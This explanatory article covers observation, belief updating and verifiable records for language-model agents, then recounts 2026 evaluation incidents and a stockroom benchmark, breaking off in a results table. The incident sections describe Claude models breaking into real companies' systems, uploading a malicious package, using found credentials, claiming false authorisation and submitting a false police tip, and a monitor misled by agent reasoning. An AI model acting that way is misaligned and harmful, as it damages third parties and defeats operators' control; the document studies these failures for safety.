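# Verified observation for language-model agents that cannot inspect their environment

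## What a language-model agent sees and what it has to infer

A language-model agent is a large language model that runs in a loop, choosing an action, receiving text or an image in return, and choosing again. Companies and researchers use such agents to edit software, fill in web forms and operate databases. The agent sees only its context, meaning the text and images that the model takes as input at each step. A person at the same desk could look around for anything missing, but the agent has to infer it. Sometimes the inference is wrong, as when Anthropic's Claude models took real networks for a simulation. A wrong inference can do damage both through the agent's actions and through its account of the work, which may be all that its users read.

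### The agent loop

Suppose a user asks an agent to delete a file named report.txt. The model can only write a command to delete it. The runtime, ordinary software around the model that engineers often call a "harness", reads the command, may check that the agent has permission to run it, and runs it. The file system may or may not change. The runtime then adds whatever text the command printed to the context and calls the model again. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026), a review of this surrounding software, describes the cycle as perceiving, retrieving, planning, acting and observing. It adds that production systems limit the number of steps, the cost and the time, since an agent without such limits can loop indefinitely.

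The runtime also controls what the model sees. When the context fills up, runtimes drop older turns or replace them with a summary that the model then works from.

*Computing with Agentic Oracles* (Wang, 2026) defines a deterministic environment as a tuple (E, A, O, f, g, e₀), where E is the set of states, A the set of actions, O the set of observations, and e₀ the starting state. The transition function f gives the state f(e, u) that results when the agent takes action u in state e. If a command cannot run, the state does not change, so f(e, u) = e. The observation function g maps a state to what an observer can learn of it, such as a directory listing or a test report. Wang leaves out environments classed as stochastic, such as a live web service or a file that another program edits at the same time.

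The agent receives g(e) rather than the state e itself, and g can map many states to the same observation. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (Long, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses file deletion as its example: deleting report.txt may print nothing informative, yet a later attempt to read the file should fail with an error. To put this into Wang's notation, we count the terminal's latest output as part of the state, because g depends only on the state, while what a terminal prints also depends on the command. In e₀ the file exists and the terminal is blank. The agent then issues a forced deletion, which on Unix systems prints no error if the file is missing. If the agent typed the name correctly, the new state lacks the file, but if it misspelled the name, nothing is deleted and the new state equals e₀. The terminal is blank in both cases.

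The same observation is therefore consistent with both states. Anything the agent then writes about report.txt is based on its own command and general knowledge of how such commands behave. Trying to read the file would distinguish the two states, but would take one more action.

Long and colleagues faced the same problem in building simulators, where one language model plays the environment for another. Their simulator has to keep track of the fact that the file is gone, even though nothing in the earlier output shows it. They therefore keep an explicit list of what currently holds, separate from the transcript. If the list has no entry for something, the simulator treats it as unknown rather than absent. Agents that act in real environments could use the same rule.

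### Belief under partial observation

The theory of acting without full sight of the world is older than language models. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, begin with a robot in an office building that sometimes overshoots when it turns and sometimes mistakes a corridor for a corner. The formal model is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. An action moves the world from one state to another with certain probabilities, and the agent then gets an observation whose probability depends on the action and on the state it landed in. The agent keeps a belief b, which assigns a probability to every state. After action a and observation o, the new belief in a state s′ is

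b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) ÷ Pr(o | a, b)

T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′, and O(s′, a, o) is the probability of seeing o on arrival in s′. (O is a function here, unlike Wang's O, which is a set.) The sum is the belief the agent should hold after acting and before looking. Multiplying by O(s′, a, o) corrects this prediction for what the agent saw, and the divisor makes the probabilities add up to one.

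Kaelbling and colleagues give a small example in which four squares lie in a row from west to east and the third is the goal. The agent can tell whether it is on the goal, but the other squares look alike. A move goes the intended way with probability 0.9 and the opposite way otherwise, and a move into a wall leaves the agent where it was. At first the agent assigns a probability of one third to each square other than the goal. After it moves east, but before it observes anything, the predicted probabilities for the four squares are about 0.07, 0.30, 0.33 and 0.30. It does not see the goal, so the third probability drops to zero and the others scale up to 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45. After it moves east again and still does not see the goal, the probabilities are 0.100, 0.164, 0 and 0.736, so the agent can infer from its two moves and from not seeing the goal that it is probably in the fourth square.

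The update needs both the prediction and the correction. In *Belief-State Engine*, Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026) admit that the algorithm in an earlier version of their paper left out the prediction, an omission that gives the wrong belief whenever an action changes the state. The correction leaves the agent's belief unchanged if the observation is equally probable in every state the agent considers possible. After the silent deletion, for example, a blank terminal is as likely with the file gone as with the file still there.

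It also matters that the belief is a whole distribution. Kaelbling and colleagues argue that acting on the single most probable state is insufficient in general, because a lost agent should behave differently from a confident one, for example by asking for directions or reading a map. In their framework, every action changes the world to some extent and yields some information, so sensing actions are not a separate class. A good plan weighs both effects.

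### Language models and the belief update

Nobody has shown that a language-model agent computes this update for the environment in which it works. Standard agents act on a growing prompt that contains the whole history of actions and observations. *PABU* (2026), a paper on training agents to keep a compact summary instead, points out that in practice neither the environment's dynamics nor the best mapping from history to belief is known. Chattopadhayay and Halder add that two histories can justify the same belief but differ in order, length or formatting, and that a model will generally act differently when it reads different text. Their argument doesn't establish how far a model departs from the ideal, and the departure could be slight. Their remedy is a separate program that computes the update and shows the model only the resulting probabilities. The program requires a finite list of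 possible states and known probabilities for every transition and observation, which nobody has for a website or a company's file server.

Language models can form accurate beliefs about a hidden state from what they observe, at least in some settings. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six open models strings of 20,000 letters from hidden Markov models, which are small random processes that move between hidden states and emit a letter with each move. The correct belief about the hidden state can be calculated exactly for such a process. A linear probe (a simple regression on the model's internal activations) recovered that belief well: across 40 processes and six models, the best fit in each case had an R² between 0.83 and 0.99, where 1 is perfect. When the researchers replaced the relevant part of the activations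 with an unrelated belief, the model's predictions became much worse, so the model seems to use what the probe finds.

The setting is very different from an agent's work. The researchers picked processes that the models predict well, and the models took no actions. The alphabet had only two or three letters, and the predictions took 5,000 to 10,000 letters to settle. For most combinations of model and process, the activations held better information for prediction than the model's final output reflected, which is a reason not to assume that a model writes down everything it has worked out. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) reports that transformers, the type of network behind these models, can do exact inference on deliberately simple tasks. *Geometric Scaling of Bayesian Inference in LLMs* (2025) looks for the same internal structure in production-scale models. It expressly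 does not claim that they compute true posteriors for natural language, where there is no tractable correct answer for comparison.

An outsider can infer what an agent in a real environment believes only from what the agent writes and does, but can ask it to write down more of its beliefs. In *Agent-BRACE*, Singh, Khan and colleagues (2026) trained one small model to list claims about the environment, each with a label on a seven-step scale from "confirmed" to "unknown", and a second model to act on the list. In three text-based games, the pair's success rate was higher than that of a model trained to choose actions directly, by 14.5 percentage points with one base model and 5.3 with another. Reducing the scale to "confirmed" and "unknown" lowered the pair's success rate with the second base model by 14 points, so the intermediate labels were apparently useful.

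It is less clear whether the labels matched the facts. The researchers used the Brier score, the average squared gap between a stated probability and the truth, so lower is better. It fell from 0.40 to 0.28 over an episode. They describe 0.28 as well below chance, but they put chance at 0.25, so the score is still worse than chance. Some of the excess may come from their scoring, which counts "unknown" as a probability of about zero. Written beliefs can evidently help an agent act even when they describe the environment inaccurately.

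Memory can make this worse. *Belief Memory* (2026) observes that existing memory systems store conclusions from noisy observations as settled fact. If an agent sees a blank terminal and writes "report.txt deleted" in its notes, the note leaves out the agent's uncertainty, and a later session cannot recover it from the note.

### Ten steps, with and without a check

Small error rates compound when an agent infers that each step of a task succeeded instead of checking. Suppose a task has ten steps, each relying on the one before, and each step succeeds 95% of the time if the earlier ones did. If the agent checks nothing, all ten succeed with probability 0.95^10, or about 0.60. An agent that reports success because every step was routine will therefore be wrong in about 40% of such tasks.

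If a check after each step passes 99% of successes and 1% of failures, a pass is 99 times as likely after a success as after a failure. A pass therefore raises the odds that the step succeeded from 19:1 to 1,881:1, a probability of about 0.9995. If all ten steps pass and the errors are independent, the probability that the whole task succeeded is about 0.995.

A report that always reads "done", by contrast, is as probable after a failure as after a success, so the odds stay at 19 to 1 and the belief stays at 0.95 for each step and 0.60 for all ten. If the reporter writes "done" after every success and after four in five failures, the message raises the belief in one step only to 0.96. "Done" is stronger evidence of success the less often the reporter writes it after a failure.

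Checking a step does not make it more likely to succeed, and all ten checks pass in only about 54% of tasks. In the rest, the agent learns which step probably went wrong and, if that step is safe to repeat, can retry it until the check passes. With retries, nearly every task ends at 0.995, and the agent makes about 6% more attempts.

Whether a step can be repeated safely matters because a step that fails its check still has about a 16% chance of having succeeded, and repeating a payment that went through means paying twice. Wang calls an action a "goal loss" if it puts the goal out of reach unless the agent can return to an earlier state. A check after such an action comes too late to help the agent, although the people who have to repair the damage will still want the result.

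The independence condition is the weakest assumption behind the figure of 0.995. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the check is broken and passes everything. Ten passes then give about 0.987 confidence in the task as a whole, which more than doubles the remaining doubt. Further passes from the same check would do little to reduce the chance that it is broken. A "check" in which the agent rereads its own notes is an extreme case, since any error in the notes is also an error in the check.

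### The agent and the people who check it

An agent can use an observation to learn what is true so that it can act well, and people can use one to learn what the agent did. Zhou and colleagues make this distinction for the records a runtime keeps. Outside the agent, the records support debugging, compliance audits and incident analysis. Inside it, they feed results back into later steps.

Information for the agent has to reach the context before the next decision and be short enough to fit. *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* (2026) offers some evidence that such information helps. It finds that agents decide better when they can consult accurate beliefs about the current state, though researchers had built the belief models by hand for each benchmark. Information for people can arrive later, but it has to last and should not depend on the agent's own account. If a runtime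 logs every command to a file the model never reads, an auditor can use the log but the agent learns nothing from it. A test result that enters the context can inform the agent's next decision, but an auditor can't check it later if it disappears when the session ends.

"People" includes the operator, who runs the agent and its runtime, and the owner, for whom the agent acts. The owner may be the operator's customer. A log that the operator can edit may be all the operator needs but still be weak evidence for an owner who suspects the operator.

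This subject has no settled name. Engineers put much of it under "observability", meaning that people can see what the agent did. Decision theorists use "partial observability" for a different problem, in which the agent cannot see the whole state of the world. A working term for what both groups would want is a "verified observation channel", meaning a source of information about the environment that the model does not write and whose origin and integrity someone can check.

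### Four questions for any case

The observer may be the model, the runtime, a second program, or the outside service the agent acted on. Its recipient may be the agent, the operator, the owner, or a stranger who reads the observation a year later.

A check on a record might verify any of three easily confused properties. Integrity means that the record is unchanged and comes from the party named in it. Support means that the recorded evidence bears out the claim drawn from it. Completeness means that no relevant action is missing. A record can have any one of these without the others. For example, an intact log of a test run does not support the claim "all tests pass" if the run covered only half of the tests.

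The recipient always has to trust some person or program. A directory listing, for example, is only as reliable as the program that produced it. But a design can shift trust from a party that has a reason to distort the account, or that tends to guess, to one with neither problem.

Most of the tools for integrity come from cryptography, and three of them recur.

A hash function turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length. The same data always produces the same hash, and for a sound function nobody knows a practical way to find two different inputs with the same hash. Anyone who kept the hash of a file can detect a later change to the file. The hash must be stored where the person changing the file cannot replace it, because anyone can compute a new hash for an altered file.

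With a shared-key authentication code, the sender computes a short tag from the data and a secret key, and a recipient who holds the same key recomputes the tag and compares the two. A match shows that the data came unaltered from someone with the key. But the recipient could also have made the tag, so a match can't prove to a third party that the sender did.

In a public-key signature scheme, the signer keeps a private key and publishes a matching public key. Only the private key can produce a valid signature, and anyone with the public key can verify it, so the scheme suits records that strangers may need to check. The signer must keep the private key secret, and verifiers need a reliable way to learn whose public key they have.

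With these tools, a runtime or a service can issue a receipt, a signed or hashed record of one action and its result. Software can also link many records into a tamper-evident log, for instance with a tree of hashes called a Merkle tree, so that any later change, deletion or reordering can be detected. Signing or logging a report does not change how well it supports a claim. If the runtime signs the report that always reads "done", the signature is valid, but the belief in the step stays at 0.95.

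For the deletion of report.txt, the four questions come out as follows under several arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who observes | Who receives it | What the check verifies | Whom to trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent reports "deleted" | Nobody; the model infers it from its own command | The user | Nothing | The agent |
| The runtime lists the folder and adds the listing to the context | The runtime | The agent | That the file is absent at that moment | The runtime and the file system |
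| The runtime also stores the listing with an authentication code for the owner | The runtime | The agent and the owner | The same, and that nobody without the key has altered the record | The runtime and everyone who holds the key |
| A storage service signs a receipt for the deletion | The service | Anyone with the public key | That the service issued this statement in these words | The service, and whoever vouches for its key |

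The recipient would not learn from any of these arrangements that the agent had deleted a second file in another folder. Detecting that deletion would require a complete record of the agent's actions, and nine receipts can all have valid signatures even if the agent took ten actions.

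## Claude models that took real networks for a simulation

In 2026 several Claude models broke into other people's computers, which they treated as part of an exercise. Their developer, the AI company Anthropic, was testing how well they could attack computer systems and had told them that they were in a simulation without internet access. Because of a misconfiguration, they could reach the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gave the first account on 30 July. In September the company published a much longer analysis and withdrew part of its first explanation.

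### Three incidents in six runs

These tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model gets a fictional scenario and has to break into another machine to find a hidden piece of text, the "flag". Irregular, an outside company, built the environments. Anthropic told the models in the prompt that there was no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left a connection open without either knowing. Anthropic also set no limits in the prompt on where the models could look for the flag. The models had been safety-trained but ran without the filters and monitoring that Anthropic adds to its public versions, because the tests were meant to measure what the models could do.

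A prompt like this gives the agent a strong starting belief that the network is simulated. Designers of such exercises also fill them with realistic details, so a realistic-looking company on the network is only weak evidence that the company exists. The models' first steps outside the exercise were therefore an understandable mistake. The models differed in what they did as evidence grew that the network was real.

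Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents, which spanned six runs. Four of the six used Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest of the three models involved. After failing to get into a fictional company, the model found a real one with nearly the same name, took credentials, and reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs it eventually wrote in its reasoning that the system was real. In two of them it argued that the real company must be part of the exercise. The fact that the target was real never led it to stop the attack.

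Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package on PyPI, the public registry from which most Python programmers install software. Early in the run it reasoned that doing this on the real internet would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It later concluded that the setting was staged, because it did not recognise the certificate authorities (the organisations that vouch for the identity of websites) and the system clock showed a date in 2026. The certificates were genuine and the year was 2026. A model learns from data gathered before its release, so a correct clock will often show a later date than anything in that data.

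The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company that installs new packages to scan them, and Mythos 5 used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. When the scanners began to install the package, the model took them for scripted actors in the exercise.

The third model was an internal one that Anthropic uses for research. When it lost contact with its assigned target, it scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's application. For most of the run it treated everything it reached as simulated. It then noticed that the compromised machine was in an account with no connection to the exercise, concluded that the target was real, and stopped.

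### What the models believed

In July Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The models had followed instructions under a false belief that the company had given them, and it called that belief arguably reasonable. But it said that Mythos 5 had not behaved well in going to such lengths to publish the package, whatever it believed, and that even the research model should have stopped sooner.

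Critics were less willing to blame the set-up. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* describes a model that kept pursuing its goal after its own reasoning had flagged a problem. That description fits Mythos 5 and Opus 4.7 well. By the end of August, Anthropic itself was naming motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions, alongside the operational failure, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

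In its September analysis, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed based on their stated beliefs. It now thought that their reasoning had leaned towards concluding that they were in a simulation, despite considerable evidence against it.

The main support for this is a test in which the researchers showed each tool result from the Mythos 5 run, on its own, to a fresh copy of the model and asked whether it pointed to a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system, while the model had clearly done so for only about 1% during the run. For the research model, the figures were 66% and 31% in the stretch where it was actively investigating the question. Part of the gap may be reasonable, since the fresh copies had not read the prompt's assurance that there was no internet. But the gap is still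 very large for Mythos 5, which suggests that enough of the environment state had reached the context for the model to doubt the prompt.

The belief update described earlier helps show where the research model went wrong. The model concluded that it was in a sealed replica of the whole internet. A genuine certificate is as probable in a perfect copy of the internet as on the real network, so no amount of realism can count against the copy. The model should have accounted for how probable such a replica was before it considered the evidence.

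A small doubt should also have affected what the models did. The researchers interrupted a replay of the Mythos 5 run and asked the model for the probability that the target was real. It answered 5%. When they asked why it was going ahead, it lowered the figure to between 1 and 2% and carried on. An agent that takes into account every possibility in its belief, as Kaelbling and colleagues recommend, would weigh even a 5% chance of attacking strangers against the value of capturing a flag in an exercise.

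It is unclear whether Mythos 5 believed what it wrote. Just after it committed to the upload, it acknowledged possible real-world effects in up to about 88% of its answers to inserted questions. After about 180 more actions, it did so in only about 15%. It acknowledged them 27% of the time when the question came as a private note that the operators would not read, compared with 13% otherwise. Anthropic also used tools that turn a model's internal activations into short descriptions. In 19% of the 234 actions where the model called the environment simulated, the descriptions suggested that the environment was real. These descriptions can include made-up details, and Anthropic treats them as weak evidence.

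### What a true statement about the network would have changed

Anthropic tested this fairly directly by cutting the transcripts off at chosen points, changing the text given to the model, and letting the model continue many times.

| Model and point in the run | What the researchers added | What the model then did |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5, about to commit to the upload | Technical signs of a real system | Acted outside the exercise in about 45% of reruns, much as it did without the signs |
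| Mythos 5, same stage | A line stating that the host was live on the public internet | Never uploaded the package by the original route; in 22% of reruns, looked for a simulated one |
| Opus 4.7, on finding the real company | A registration record showing a business several years old | Acted against the company in about 67% of reruns, compared with 69% without the record |
| Opus 4.7, same point | A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted | Acted in about 23%, nearly always only to read |
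| Opus 4.7, same point | A forceful note in the user's turn prohibiting access | Never acted |
| Research model, on seeing a real company's name | A statement in its own reasoning that the target was real | Stopped in every rerun, compared with 5.5% without the statement |

A trustworthy statement of network status would probably have prevented the upload by Mythos 5. When reruns included technical signs of a real system, the model wrote in 88% of them that the target might be real, up from 11%, but it went ahead as often as before. Stating the network's status explicitly did work, but the model could not check that statement, just as it could not check the false one in the prompt. The rerun shows that Mythos 5 acts on an explicit statement, but not whether it can tell a true one from a false one. Whoever supplies the statement would therefore have to guarantee its truth.

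Opus 4.7 already knew that its target was real, so the same statement would have changed little. It was mistaken about permission, and in 75% of answers it told the researchers that it was authorised to access the system. When they asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's live system, it conceded every time that its actions were not permitted. An operator can also state permissions in the context, for example by listing the systems in scope, and Anthropic thinks it likely that a clear list would have kept the models off the internet. Kok Tin Gan, co-founder of the security firm NyxLab, told the Associated Press that the task is to govern what authority an agent has, which actions need approval and how to keep it within scope (Chan, 2026, *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*).

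The research model's results are harder to interpret. It stopped by itself in the original run, but the 5.5% figure suggests that this was partly luck. The researchers had written the statement that made it stop every time into its own reasoning, which is a much stronger intervention than an observation from outside. In another rerun, they replayed its earlier investigation and showed it only unambiguous evidence that the internet was real. It then left the real targets alone, but always began searching for other targets that might be simulated.

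The model was apparently looking for a way to finish a task that had become impossible. When the researchers added an instruction allowing it to end the task without penalty if the environment had failed, it gave up within four turns of losing its target in every rerun. A fourth incident, which Anthropic disclosed in September, supports this reading. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its own target and tried eight times to abandon the exercise, but the command for doing so was broken. The model then broke into a third party's machine, which it took for part of the exercise.

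The timing of a reminder also matters. When the researchers inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope, Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of reruns if the reminder was the last thing in its context, but in only 40% if three of its own turns followed. The runs lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, so a true statement at the start might have lost its effect long before it was needed. A runtime would do better to repeat the statement just before any action that reaches a new system.

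Someone would also have to establish the network status. Anthropic believed what its prompt said, but nobody had checked it against the machines. The runtime could test the connection before each run and stop the run from starting if the result contradicts the prompt. To be reliable, the test has to cover every route out of the environment. Testing only from the agent's own machine would not have been enough, because although Opus 4.7 had a direct connection, the research model reached the internet through other machines in the exercise, and Mythos 5 did so with credentials it found during the task. Anthropic lists this kind of validation among the measures that could have prevented the incidents.

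An agent can misuse a connection it is authorised to use. In July the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model also took a series of unauthorised actions there. According to *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026), Anthropic later called the model's behaviour severe because it had used fake identities to submit malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

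### Telling a model that it is in a test

Anthropic warned in July that three isolated incidents were not a controlled comparison. The models differed in age and training, and each faced a different exercise. But Anthropic also noted that only the most recent model had stopped, which is consistent with more advanced models behaving better. The 5.5% figure considerably weakens that suggestion.

To compare models more fairly, the company built a simulated exercise whose only solution was out of bounds. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% and 33% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models took such actions only after writing that the environment was simulated. They were right, so it is hard to tell what they would do on a real network.

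This problem affects behavioural tests in general. A model that believes it is being tested may behave better than it otherwise would, or more recklessly because nothing seems to be at stake. In its documentation of Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic declined to give full results for one set of tests because the model had often remarked that it was being tested (quoted in Willison, 2025). METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, recommended studying this awareness more deeply when it reviewed Anthropic's risk report on Opus 4.6.

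Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside its test environment in 3.1% of more than 1,800 scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. But Mythos 5.2 also said more often than recent earlier Claude models that it suspected it was being tested, which Anthropic acknowledges makes behaviour in real settings harder to predict. Some of the improvement could come from this suspicion.

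A verified observation channel therefore makes testing harder. If it truthfully reports "simulation" in every exercise, testers can measure a model's skill but learn little about its restraint when harm is possible. If testers make it report "real network" inside a simulation, it is no longer trustworthy, and a model that finds out has a reason to doubt it in real use. A partial solution is to report only what the agent needs to act properly, such as which systems it may touch. That list is the same whether or not the exercise is real, so it reveals much less about the test. This is also the kind of information that changed Opus 4.7's behaviour.

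### Records that nobody read

The earliest incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July date from April. The evidence was in the transcripts all along, but the company did not begin its review until 23 July, two days after OpenAI announced that its own models had escaped a test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic stopped all cyber evaluations the same day and had identified the three incidents by the next. On 27 July it notified Irregular and the affected organisations. The two organisations it could reach had noticed nothing. PyPI's automatic security systems had removed the package within an hour, without any knowledge of the test. The security firm Sophos credits Anthropic with catching the activity by auditing itself, but thinks the timeline could have been better.

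The January incident with Opus 4.6 went unnoticed even longer. The July review covered runs in which Anthropic believed a model could have reached the internet, and it missed a set of transcripts from runs that turned out to have had access too. The company noticed them only in August, while gathering material for METR. Anthropic had apparently made a mistake similar to the models', believing that these runs had no internet access, and so had not reviewed them. In the next search, software scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that the software flagged. This search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe.

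A model that reads the records can be misled by the agent's reasoning. Anthropic ran one of its monitors, a model that reads transcripts for dangerous behaviour, on the Mythos 5 run. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the agent's written reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. Removing the reasoning does not always help, since the same monitor caught the research model's intrusion only because that model had written about the harm it had done. To establish what an agent did, a reviewer still needs the commands and results separately from the agent's explanation of them.

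In the second case, on 18 July, an automated test had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent sample tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One was a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder. The model submitted a tip through the page's form, claiming to have seen someone matching the description near the scene. The page described no suspect, according to PhillyVoice. The test's instructions barred the model from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive. They did not rule out submitting forms, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*.

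Haiku 4.5's error differs from that of Mythos 5 because nobody had told Haiku 4.5 that the police site was a simulation. Anthropic's records indicate that the model wrote the tip as sample content for a practice task, but the form led to a real police department. In another incident from the same disclosure, a research model was supposed to practise on a copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model submitted the form on the real site. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (Anderson, 2026) reports that Anthropic attributes most of these cases to "persistence", in which Claude works around an obstacle instead of stopping. Anat Lior, a law professor writing in PhillyVoice, concludes that operators should tell agents what they may do and check anything an agent sends into the real world.

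Two organisations held a record of the false tip. Anthropic had its test logs, and the police had the submission itself, which their system had marked as spam and never forwarded to investigators. Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model had sent it, and told the police on 7 October. The police then looked for the submission and found it. They called the delay unacceptable. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* recounts that Anthropic ended the test process and added a further validation step for future tests. Both records were accurate, so far as anyone has reported, but the false tip went uncorrected for more than two months because nobody had read them. Better signatures or tamper-evident storage would not have shortened that time, but a rule that held each form for approval, or an alert on the first submission to an outside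 site, could have done so.

There is still no independent account of the break-ins. Anthropic signed an agreement giving METR access to transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks, but METR appears not to have published its findings by early November 2026. Two other METR publications from that autumn are easy to mistake for those findings. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relies only on Anthropic's own risk report. METR's report of 5 November covers the use of AI in Anthropic's research, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* describes it as separate from the investigation of the incidents.

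Outsiders have confirmed at least one detail. *The recent Anthropic security incident* (Hakan, 2026) reports that a member of an online group that looks for traces of AI agents on the open web correctly identified the package Mythos 5 had uploaded. The models' beliefs are much harder to check from outside. Anthropic has released the Mythos 5 transcript, but it did the reruns and the readings of internal activations itself.

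## Two experiments that control what the agent can observe

Opus 4.7 continued its attack after recognising that the target was real, so an agent can act badly even when its beliefs are true. A success rate doesn't show how many failures come from not seeing the state of the environment and how many from acting badly on what the agent does see, because both result in a failed task. Two studies from 2026 help separate these causes by controlling what the agent observes. One compares the agent with a program that receives exactly the same information, and the other changes how the agent sees the task but keeps the task itself the same.

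Researchers use the term "knowing-doing gap" loosely for cases where a model understands something but acts badly on it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, applies the term to a model that can write down the right algorithm for a problem but can't carry it out, and suggests having an ordinary interpreter run the algorithm instead. That remedy doesn't help much when the agent has to decide under uncertainty and nobody has the right algorithm.

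### A stockroom with six hidden causes

*STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) puts a language model in charge of ordering stock for an electronics importer for 26 simulated weeks. The agent has to keep the total cost low. It starts with 80 units, and customers normally want about 20 a week. Shipping a unit by sea through the Suez Canal costs about $4 and takes three weeks. Air freight costs $15 a unit and takes one week, but is limited to 20 units a week. Each unit the agent is short of customer demand costs $20, and each unit in stock or in transit costs $1 a week.

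Six hidden factors affect these costs: demand, the reliability of the cheapest supplier, freight rates, congestion at the port, the quality of incoming batches, and the state of the canal. Each shifts at random between normal conditions and trouble. The agent's weekly dashboard lists its stock, its shipments and the week's demand, along with symptoms of each factor, such as how many days ships wait for a berth. Some symptoms are deliberately misleading. The supplier's scorecard shows a rating one grade better than the true one, and a false alarm at the canal produces the same drop in traffic as the first week of a real closure. The agent can pay $30 for a briefing on the true state of the canal or $25 for an audit of the supplier. It must also write a rationale for every order, which the researchers use as evidence of what it believed.

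The agent's orders never affect the hidden factors, so the software can generate every event and noisy reading from a single number, the seed, before a run begins. All agents face the same 26 weeks.

### One week's order

Deb and Krishnan print a week from seed 1 in which a textbook stock rule is in charge. The rule ignores all the symptoms and orders enough to bring its total stock, including shipments on the way, up to a fixed target:

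S = μL + zσ√L

Here μ is the average weekly demand (20 units), σ its standard deviation (4), L the number of weeks to cover (4), and z a safety factor of about 1.67, calculated from the costs of holding stock and running out. The target is about 93. In week 10 the shelf is empty, 27 units are arriving and 38 are still at sea, so the rule gives an order of 28. Customers want 29 units, but only 27 are available. The week costs $80.19 for shipping, $66 for goods in transit and $40 for the two missed sales.

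An agent that read the symptoms would notice that demand was well above 20 and that the forecast for the next week was 28. Promotions in this simulation raise average demand to 26 for four weeks. The shipments already at sea will bring 23 units in week 11 and 15 in week 12. Air freight booked in week 11 would arrive in week 12, but a sea order, which seems the natural response, would not arrive until week 14. In week 12 the agent will be 11 units short if demand is still 26 and five short if it has dropped back to 20.

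Suppose the agent thinks there is a 60% chance that the surge will last through week 12. Leaving aside random variation and the small value of leftover units, its options look like this:

| Units flown in | Cost if the surge lasts | Cost if it ends | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $220 | $100 | $172 |
| 5 | $195 | $75 | $147 |
| 11 | $165 | $165 | $165 |
| 20 | $300 | $300 | $300 |

The best choice is to fly in five. If the agent could first find out whether the surge would last, it would fly in 11 or five accordingly, at an expected cost of $129. Perfect information is therefore worth $18 to an agent that would otherwise make the best choice. An agent with the same 60% belief that does nothing wastes $25, and one that overreacts and flies in 20 wastes $153.

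Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, split an agent's expected loss in this way:

Δ = R + I

Δ is the loss compared with someone who knows the true state. R, the belief-action gap, is the loss compared with the best single action under the agent's own belief. I is the value of perfect state information. For the agent that panics, Δ is $171, of which $153 is R and $18 is I. The promotion in seed 1 lasted through week 12, so flying in 11 would probably have been cheapest, but flying in five was the better decision for an agent that was only 60% sure.

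### A reference policy with the same information

The researchers built a reference policy that reads only the agent's dashboard, because comparing the agents with a program that could see the hidden factors would have mixed R and I. The policy keeps an exact belief about each factor, using the kind of update that Kaelbling and colleagues describe, and samples about 200 possible futures from those beliefs. It then tries a short list of actions against every future and chooses the cheapest.

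The agent's skill score places its cost between those of the stock rule and the reference policy:

skill = (C_rule − C_agent) ÷ (C_rule − C_reference)

An agent that does no better than the rule scores 0, and one that matches the reference policy's average over 20 runs scores 1. On seed 1, the rule cost $9,101, the reference policy $6,932 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 $8,539, which gives Claude a skill of 0.26. An agent that saw nothing more than Claude did could, at least in principle, have saved the other $1,607.

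Deb and Krishnan acknowledge that the comparison slightly favors the reference policy, which uses the simulation's exact probabilities, while the agents get only a description in words. Some of the $1,607 could therefore reflect worse inference from the same symptoms, which weakens the claim that any shortfall must come from acting badly.

To measure what the agents believed, the researchers had a small model, GPT-5 mini, read each rationale and list the factors that the agent described as current problems. They then counted the episodes of trouble that the agent had named, where an episode is an unbroken run of weeks in which one factor is in trouble. They also calculated a "knowing-doing rate", the share of correctly diagnosed weeks in which the agent ran out of stock anyway.

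### Four models that saw the trouble

Four models each played all 50 seeds once. One seed has no skill score because the rule beat the reference policy on it. The third column below is a ratio of the researchers' weekly counts.

| Model | Episodes of trouble named | Troubled weeks correctly diagnosed | Mean skill | Seeds where it beat the rule | Diagnosed weeks that ended out of stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
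| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 74% | 0.62 | 42 | 26% |
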